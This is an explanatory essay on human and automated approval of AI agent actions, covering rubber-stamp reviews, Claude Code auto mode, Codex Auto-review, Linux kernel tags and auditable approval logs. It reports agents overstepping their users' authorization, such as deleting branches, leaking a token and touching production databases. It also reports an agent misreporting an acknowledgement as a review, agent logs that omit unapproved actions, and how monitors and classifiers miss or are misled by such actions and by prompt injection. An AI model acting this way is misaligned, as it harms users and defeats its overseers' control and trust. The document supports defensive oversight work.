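In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a similar practice at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm called PXDX checked whether the test or procedure in a claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

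Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. That comes to about 100 hours across all the doctors involved. One doctor denied 121,000 of the claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. The doctors handled claims in bulk, so the average doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

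Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials. In a letter with a Cigna doctor's signature, the company told him that a $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", though the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so most would have relied on a doctor's signature that, according to the former employees, involved no medical judgment about them.

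Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the executive who developed PXDX, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

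One successful appeal doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A 2014 Cigna presentation is better evidence of how much the doctors' signatures mattered. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, and it estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It made this estimate before any doctor had seen the claims. If doctors had been deciding case by case, Cigna would have had to guess how often they would agree with the algorithm.

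### What European law counts as human involvement

European data protection law has had to address token human approvals because it treats automated decisions differently from human ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid this rule by paying someone to click "Approve".

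Regulators anticipated that human review could become a formality. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a European data protection body, which required human oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Both bodies expected reviewers to have the competence and authority to overrule the system, and to weigh its recommendation alongside all other relevant information. The UK regulator also expected them to understand how the system reaches its results.

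Under this approach, the click matters less than what the person did before it. Suppose an agent screens loan applications and an employee confirms 50 rejections in ten seconds. The log contains 50 human decisions, but the lender would struggle to defend any of them as more than a token gesture. The rule covers only significant decisions about people, so it would apply to the loans but not to a database migration. Meeting it would show that a person took a real part in the decision, but not that the decision was right or safe.

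The two kinds of involvement are hard to tell apart in practice. Both regulators treated very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign that decisions are really automated. But if an agent is right 99 times out of 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 99 times, and someone who clicks without reading will agree every time. The overall agreement rate is therefore almost no help in judging whether a reviewer catches the agent's mistakes. Pressing reviewers to disagree more often wouldn't help either, since Green's evidence suggests that many of their overrides make decisions worse.

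### How far the argument reaches

Stephan and the Cigna doctors worked for institutions that required so many signatures that no one could have reviewed what they were signing. We can infer little from these cases about an engineer who sees two deletions a day and has an hour for each, or about the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July 2026. One exception in Green's own sources is the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect and overrode many of its errors. Green also cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and says it is an open question how much improvement is possible.

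Green's evidence also comes mostly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't look up. Someone reviewing an agent's work can often check the important point directly, for instance by testing whether a backup restores. That should make good review easier, but only for reviewers with the time and access to check, and the automation bias Green describes can affect them too.

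The criticism is stronger on incentives. If a sign-off satisfies a regulator or moves blame to an employee, it has value for the company even when the reviewer catches nothing. The company then has little reason to measure what share of problems its reviewers catch, and some reason not to, because a bad result would destroy the protection the signature provides. This is a good argument for Green's burden of proof, under which an approval step gets no credit until someone has tested it.

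Supporters of approval can answer that a named signer is useful even if the signer catches nothing. The foreclosure case supports them. Because Stephan's name was on the affidavit, a lawyer knew whom to question, and Stephan's answers exposed the practice. The blame then went mostly to the companies. Regulators acted against the servicers, and Stephan reportedly still worked at GMAC a year later, in a different unit. At Cigna, too, the patients sued the company. Elish objects only to holding people accountable for things they couldn't control.

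The Detroit detective and the Uber driver fared worse, perhaps because each case involved a single visible mistake. One bad approval looks like one person's carelessness, even if it was their four-hundredth that day, while ten thousand signatures a month are obviously the result of a company's decision. An approval log that recorded how many other requests the person answered that day, and how long each took, would make it harder to mistake the company's decision for the person's carelessness.

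## The case for replacing routine approvals with automated checks

A company that makes an employee answer hundreds of approval prompts a day could stop sending most of them. Developers who favour automated checks would replace routine approvals with fixed limits on what an agent can access and a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. They argue that these checks don't have to be perfect, as long as they stop more harm than a tired person clicking "Allow".

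Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But many users also bypass the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. Asking for approval of every action can therefore leave an agent with less supervision than asking rarely.

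### Fixed limits

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can change only certain files and contact only certain servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code in which the operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any script the agent starts. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent that could edit any file could break out of the sandbox.

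Narrow credentials work in a similar way. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's real GitHub login stays outside the sandbox. The agent holds a credential with limited powers, and a separate program checks each request before attaching the real login, for example to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be leaked from it by a user, an attacker or a "creative" model. The agent can't send the real login to a stranger, even if a tired approver would have missed the command.

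In the earlier sum, a sandbox lowers the possible loss *L*, which a reviewer can't do. This matters more now because the damage one failure could do keeps growing, even though better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and such access is now routine. Sandboxes also save time by reducing permission prompts. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code.

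How well a sandbox protects a system depends on the limits someone chose for it. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit database deletion to a configuration that let the agent write to production during a development task. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file tools run outside it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted routes out of the sandbox.

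Permission limits that are too tight stop useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that choose an agent's permissions for each task. One removed at least one permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. Those tasks would fail if the system enforced the classifiers' choices.

With automated checks, a person still decides what the agent may access, but does so once, in advance, without an agent waiting for the answer.

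### How auto mode reviews an action

A sandbox can't determine whether the user wants a particular action. An agent allowed to change a shared code repository can also delete a colleague's work in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases inside the company in which Claude went further than the user had intended. Claude deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared repository, after misreading an instruction. It also uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run migrations on a production database.

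In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews such actions before they run. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026. In the original design, many actions skipped the check:

- Tools that only read or search ran immediately, as did commands that a user had allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode set aside very broad rules, because they would have let the riskiest commands through unreviewed.
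- Edits to files in the project folder ran immediately too, on the reasoning that developers can review them afterwards through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
- Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launch of subagents.

The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already agreed. It also withheld the agent's tool results, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions.

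Without the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked a name up or invented it, such as when the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. But when Anthropic gave the classifier this information, it performed worse on real cases of overreach. Given only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

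The check has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, it runs a second time and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way to do the job rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. This rarely happens, and the earlier blocks give the person a reason to read carefully.

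### The first results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

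The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it more than doubles the misses among the 52 real cases. Anthropic could have kept the stricter setting but chose fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Anthropic concedes that for a user who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It recommends the mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks.

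### What changed by the autumn

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. Users had to choose auto mode in March, but most now get it unless they choose to be asked for approval.

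Anthropic also changed the rules. It added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. The classifier's input now includes whether the destination of a code upload is public or private and, for commands that could discard unsaved work, whether any exists. Some rules became looser. The March version blocked agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but the current version allows this by default, subject to the repository's own protections.

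To help test the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been given.

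### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence about real use comes from May and June 2026 sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm means at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

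This evidence is useful because it concerns real work and manual approval evidently let a lot of harm through. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 per million with auto mode, reversing the result. Anthropic gives no flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

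The users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and people who turned it on may have had different skills or given Claude different tasks. Anthropic reports no human check of the grading model's scores. If that model has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will overlook some of the harm the classifier let through.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar feature for Codex, in April 2026. Codex relies more on its sandbox and sends the reviewer only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox.

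| | Claude Code auto mode, original design | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| Response to repeated refusals | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
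| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

OpenAI's reviewer has more context and can look up missing facts, but it also reads text written by the agent and by outsiders, which Anthropic tried to avoid. The two miss rates don't show which design is better, because one comes from real cases and the other from synthetic ones.

Trębacz and colleagues use a sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI to illustrate the time saved. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer in some cases, and that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

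Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic by hiding hostile instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, auto mode could add little protection in this test, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Auto-review made a much larger measured difference, reducing the success rate against the OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current rate may differ.

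### An independent stress test

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests that favour auto mode, including one in which 1,053 paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic also sells the product, which is more useful when agents can run for hours without stopping. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the risks of prompt injection (hidden hostile instructions) and data theft are "far lower than the average human reviewer". Even if that is right, the average reviewer is a low standard, and the comparison leaves out agents that misjudge what their own users want.

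Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, studied that last problem in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine technical work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system where similar jobs belonged to other people or other tickets. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might affect and how much was at stake. For each request, they fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

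The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated test environments, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's permission, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of those 115 were of a kind that auto mode is designed not to review, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review. It blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed, so making it stricter would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing checked its actions.

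Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They used one model and simulated systems, and ran each request once. Another AI model judged the actions, although a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The study still shows how much the miss rate depends on the requests. No human reviewers took part, so it gives no reason to think people would have done better.

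The result fits the earlier argument that a more capable agent still can't know what nobody told it. Wang and colleagues extend that argument to the models that check agents. If two jobs could both be "my stale job", someone has to ask which one is meant. They cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. By contrast, Anthropic says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the prompt calls for them.

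Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, noting that in April 2026 none of the systems they surveyed relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That evidence is now out of date, because auto mode, which judges whether the user authorized an action, was in preview then and is now a default. Their point about missing information still holds, and it supports asking people fewer but better questions.

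Anthropic doesn't propose removing people from important decisions either. When it announced the August default, it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure". In its own software development, Anthropic combines access limits and automated reviews with people at the "highest leveraged points". The case for automation is therefore good for frequent, harmless commands but much weaker for actions such as deleting a customer table.

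### What "the classifier allowed it" means

People can overstate what an automated check shows, just as they can with a human approval. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a quarter, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier misses 17% of the dangerous ones. About two dangerous actions would go through. A report that "every action passed automated review" would sound reassuring and could still be accurate despite those two.

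The report would probably be false as well, because many actions never reach the classifier. In the invented migration, the subagent wrote a script that left out the backup. If it saved the script in the project folder, auto mode would normally allow the edit without review. Auto mode would call the classifier only when the agent tried to run the script on the live database. Someone who later found the script in a session labelled "auto mode" might wrongly assume that a model had checked it for a backup.

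Even a real verdict covers only whether an action matches the classifier's rules against harm and lacks the user's authorization. The classifier doesn't test whether the code works or whether the plan was sensible. Its verdicts can also change over time as the underlying model is replaced. The original classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so an agent's upload to the main branch could be blocked in March and the same upload allowed in November.

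One advantage of automated checks is that a company can reproduce them later, unlike an employee's state of mind when clicking "Allow". It can record the classifier's version, its rules and the exact information it received, then run the same version on known dangerous requests to estimate its catch rate. But a log entry of "allowed" is useful to a later reader only if the log includes those details and distinguishes actions the classifier approved from actions it never reviewed.

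Some automated checks also rely on human sign-offs. By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. Under the rule's wording, an approval from someone who never opened the code would count.

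## The case for approvals that state exactly what they cover

A careful approval and a careless one can leave the same entry in a log. When someone takes "approved" to mean "safe", supporters of more exact approvals therefore blame the log's designer as well as the reader, because a log with room for only one word makes that mistake easy.

The proposed remedy is for each approval to state what it means and its scope, including the exact object it covers and when it expires. In the hypothetical migration, the operator's reply would then look very different from a real permission to run the script.

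| | "Read it, thanks" | Permission to run the script |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Acknowledgement | Authorization by the owner of the customer database |
| Action | None | Run the script once |
| Object | The plan posted on Monday morning | One exact version of the script |
| Conditions | None | Someone has restored the backup successfully |
| Expiry | Not applicable | Thursday at 18:00, or earlier if the table changes |

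The first record would give a subagent no permission to act. The second would allow the migration but not the two unrelated changes released with it. Neither is an endorsement of safety, so counting either as a safety check in the quarterly report would contradict the record rather than fill a gap in it.

### Labels in the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long used tags to separate such claims. They email changes, called patches, and a patch may pass through several maintainers before it reaches the main version of the code, where Linus Torvalds has the final say. Along the way, people add tags to the patch's description, each a short line with a name and an email address. The definitions below come from the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*.

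| Tag | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cc | The person had a chance to comment and did not | Whether they read the patch, since others can add this tag for them |
| Signed-off-by | The signer wrote the patch or has the right to pass it on | Whether the code is any good |
| Acked-by | The signer has at least reviewed the patch and accepts it | Whether they accept all of it or only the part that affects their own code |
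| Tested-by | The signer tested the patch successfully in some environment | How it behaves elsewhere |
| Reviewed-by | The signer carried out a technical review and knows of no serious remaining problem | Whether the patch will work |

Of the Linux kernel's patch tags, Signed-off-by is the easiest to misread, because in ordinary English people sign off on things they approve of. The signer certifies where the code came from and that its licence allows them to submit it. Everyone who forwards the patch adds another Signed-off-by line, so a patch could carry four of them without anyone having reviewed the code.

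Acked-by can mislead in the other direction, because it sounds like a mere acknowledgement but records acceptance. Maintainers sometimes turn an informal "yep, looks good to me" into an Acked-by line, much as the agent in the migration turned "read it, thanks" into "plan reviewed". The documentation recommends that maintainers ask for an explicit statement instead, and that readers in doubt look up the original discussion in the mailing list archives, though the subagent in the migration couldn't look up the chat.

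Reviewed-by carries the strongest claim. Reviewers who add it state that they have told the submitter about any problems and are satisfied with the response. They also state that the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it. But they give no "warranties or guarantees that it will achieve its stated purpose". The claim also covers only known issues, and a reviewer who has looked at very little will know of very few.

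The kernel's tags can also lapse. If a patch changes substantially, its author should remove the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags and usually mention the removal in the notes to the new version. This depends on the author's honesty and judgment. A respected reviewer's tag makes a patch more likely to be accepted, so authors have a reason to decide that their changes weren't substantial. GitHub's automatic dismissal of old approvals avoids this weakness, but it can make a reviewer look again at a change that only corrected a typo.

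### Who may sign for an AI's code

AI agents now write some of these patches. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, these agents must not add Signed-off-by tags, because only a human can legally certify the code's origin. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by tag and take full responsibility. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule, which came out with Linux 7.0, to a 2025 maintainers' meeting where the developer Sasha Levin promised to document what they had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it.

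The rule makes the tag harder to interpret. Signed-off-by certifies only the code's origin on a handwritten patch, but on an AI-generated patch it should also mean that the signer has reviewed the code. A later reader therefore has to know whether an AI was involved. For a while there was a tag for that too. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 called for contributors to add an Assisted-by line naming the AI tool and the model version.

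Developers soon argued about what this line should contain. In July 2026 Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to replace the model's name with "LLM", on the grounds that names were free advertising for software companies and of little use to readers. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested also recording what the model had been used for, such as design, code or tests, which would have helped a reviewer more than a version number. Corbet reported that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches.

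*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel project had dropped its AI tag requirement by October. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but they now prefer to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The permanent description stored with the code no longer needs to include it. *Corporate Linux* objects that when someone finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether it came from AI-generated code. People reviewing a patch this week will still have the information, but someone who reads the code's history in five years may have to search old emails for it. The label lasted less than a year because too few of the people who had to handle it thought it was worth the effort of maintaining.

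The current rules keep one useful kind of label. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must state if it could not build or test the fix, or could not reproduce the bug. Maintainers were losing too much time on reports that nobody had verified. "Not tested" is more useful to a reader than a missing Tested-by line, which might just mean someone forgot to add it.

### A US rule that signatures must state their meaning

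The kernel's tags are a custom, but US law requires something similar for electronic records that companies such as drug manufacturers must keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 11.50 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a signed record to clearly show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. Section 11.70 requires the signature to stay linked to its record, so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means.

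The invented migration broke both of these principles, since the operator's reply changed its meaning and then became attached to a different object.

A one-word meaning for a signature may still be too vague. Schmitt (2019), in *Signatures*, answers a drug company whose auditor had objected to the label "reviewer". The company often had up to ten reviewers for a document, and nothing showed what each was responsible for checking. Schmitt's example is a procedure for cleaning factory equipment. The operators should check that someone can carry out the instructions, the validation team should compare them with earlier cleaning tests, and the health and safety executive should look for precautions with flammable solvents. If all three sign as "reviewer", a reader may assume that each checked everything, even if nobody checked the solvent precautions.

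Schmitt describes two common solutions. A company can define each reviewer's duties in a separate document, or it can state what each signature means next to the signature itself. The separate document is less work, but it helps only readers who know it exists. In an agent pipeline, a subagent may receive only a single line from an earlier step, so it is safer to keep the meaning next to the signature. Schmitt also asks whether the company needs ten reviewers, a fair question for anyone adding approval steps to a pipeline.

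The FDA's rule does little to slow anyone down. People who sign several records in one continuous session must enter both parts of their login, such as an ID and a password, for the first signature, but only one part for each signature after that. This is sensible for someone who has just reviewed a stack of related documents, but it also lets someone sign the whole stack unread and label every signature "review".

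### Why a click on screen is not enough

Labels don't stop an agent from doing something the person didn't approve. To prevent that, the system has to tie each approval to a specific action and block any action without a matching approval. Engineers call this binding.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on rules for agent approvals. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) builds on OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another without sharing the user's password. In OAuth, a separate authorization server asks the user to approve the access and then issues a permission called a grant. An agent's own interface may also ask the user to confirm an action, but the draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It requires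 them to be tied to a grant from the authorization server and forbids the agent from treating a click in its own window as sufficient.

When the approval prompt is part of the agent's software, the same software displays the request, receives the answer and logs it. A fault or a successful attack could change any of these, and the log would still look normal. If the authorization server instead sends the request to an app on the user's phone, as the draft suggests, the agent never handles the answer.

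To limit how far some permissions reach, Kasselman and colleagues also recommend in the draft that a tool use short-lived transaction tokens when it passes a request among its own internal services. These tokens cannot be used if someone changes a detail such as the amount, so they are close to approvals that state what they cover and when they expire.

This is still a work in progress and imposes no legal duty. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and has since replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The rule about on-screen confirmations remains, since *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the same words from the new text. Zhao also finds that the new draft's minimum list of things to log includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet the minimum without showing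 what the person had approved. The protocol suggested for asking the user also fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation mid-task, which is when most approval prompts appear.

### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits*, mentioned earlier for its point about who holds the login, proposes a stricter check for actions that a system can't easily undo, such as merging code or publishing an article. The agent never holds the credential for the action. A separate program called the commit adapter holds it, and reads the approval record immediately before acting. The adapter goes ahead only if four conditions hold:

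1. **Coverage.** The work passed through the kind of approval step that the policy requires for the route it took. An approval from a different route does not count.
2. **Policy.** The reviewer decided under the same version of the policy, and the same state of the approval records, that the system fixed at the start.
3. **Identity.** The file about to go out is the one the reviewer approved. The system compares hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. If the reviewer edited the file, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result.
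4. **Reuse and automation.** If the system reuses an earlier decision, the circumstances must match, the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority, and a new record must point back to the original decision. If an automated rule made the decision, the checks it relies on must have passed.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. In the migration, the third condition alone would have stopped the script on Thursday, because nobody had approved a file with that hash.

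The evidence so far comes from simulations and old records. The researchers generated 999 workflow plans, some with an approval step that was missing, wrong or incomplete. Their checking program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. Wherever the data included the item being decided on, the rebuilt record reproduced that item's hash.

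*Guarded Commits* also simulated reusing a reviewer's earlier decision whenever the circumstances matched. For code, a match required the same change and the same test results, and reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. For writing suggestions, a match was based on the preceding text and the prompt template, so two different suggestions could count as the same case. Reuse would have avoided 72% of those reviews, but in about 38% of the avoided cases the person had decided differently. Approvals with a strict scope thus saved reviewers almost no work, while those with a loose scope covered many things reviewers had not agreed to.

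The records did help to find the cause of a similar problem in the translation data. The researchers tried a rule that skipped human review for short, low-risk passages that had passed some automatic checks. In roughly 63% of the extra cases the rule covered, the outcome differed from what the human translator had done. The researchers could trace these differences to the rule because each record showed which rule had been applied. Some differences may have been matters of taste, since translators often smooth out text that is already correct.

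Nobody has yet compared guarded commits with an approval system in daily use. The design fails if the agent can get the credential some other way. In coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, the agent can typically reach the user's own login through the terminal, although the web version of Claude Code keeps the GitHub login out of the agent's reach. Even when the design works, the adapter can confirm only that a valid decision covers the action, not that the decision was right.

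### Three emails and one claim

Organizations also make general claims about their approvals that a customer or auditor may want to check. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and sends them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which period it covers or which records would show whether it is true.

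Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The firm would then reword its sentence to claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, before an email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

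The new claim is narrower than the original. It excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single batch. A customer who read only the first sentence would probably have expected more.

The evidence comes from three logs, one written by the agent, one by the authorization server, and one by the mail gateway that every external email has to pass through.

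Email tx-19 meets the policy, and three separately written records support this. The agent's log contains a grant number. According to the server's log, a user called alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and file at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and calculated a matching hash for the attachment.

Email tx-23 alone makes the claim about March false, because P-7 requires a grant and the email was sent without one. It went to a press address with an attachment, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under alvarez's name, but neither that log nor the server's, which is complete for the relevant period, has a grant that covers the email. Someone using alvarez's account apparently clicked to confirm, and alvarez may well have wanted to send the email, but that does not satisfy P-7.

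**Email tx-31 is undecidable.** The agent's log contains no grant for this email and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data to new storage. The remaining records don show whether alvarez approved a grant, so an auditor who reported a violation would be treating a missing record as proof that no grant existed. Zhao wants auditors to report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

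A signed log can also be incomplete. In the same example, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log, which has a valid signature, lists only three. The signature shows that those three entries are authentic, but not that there were only three emails. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by an agent's own software revealed none of 28 deliberately omitted or invented entries, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

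Zhao also proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent's own log can never be enough to support such a claim. In one version of March, the agent sent three properly approved emails. In another, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, but the claim is true only in the first. No method that reads only this log can tell them apart, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". An independent record such as the gateway's can reveal the fourth email. A single clear exception is enough to contradict the claim, but to support it, the auditor would need evidence that every email went through the gateway and would then have to match each one to a grant.

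Even the records for tx-19 show only that someone signed in to the alvarez account approved sending a particular file to a particular recipient. Alvarez may have read every page, or may have recognized the recipient's name and approved the file without opening it. Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that can't be established even when every record is present, along with who bears legal responsibility. In the earlier table's terms, tx-19 is well documented as "authorized", but the logs contain no evidence for "read", "understood" or "judged safe".

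The example is a teaching case, and Zhao has not tested the method on a working system. The method is still useful for evaluating a vendor's promises. A buyer told that a person approves every external email can ask what counts as approval, who writes the record, and whether an outsider can see it.

### What exact records cost

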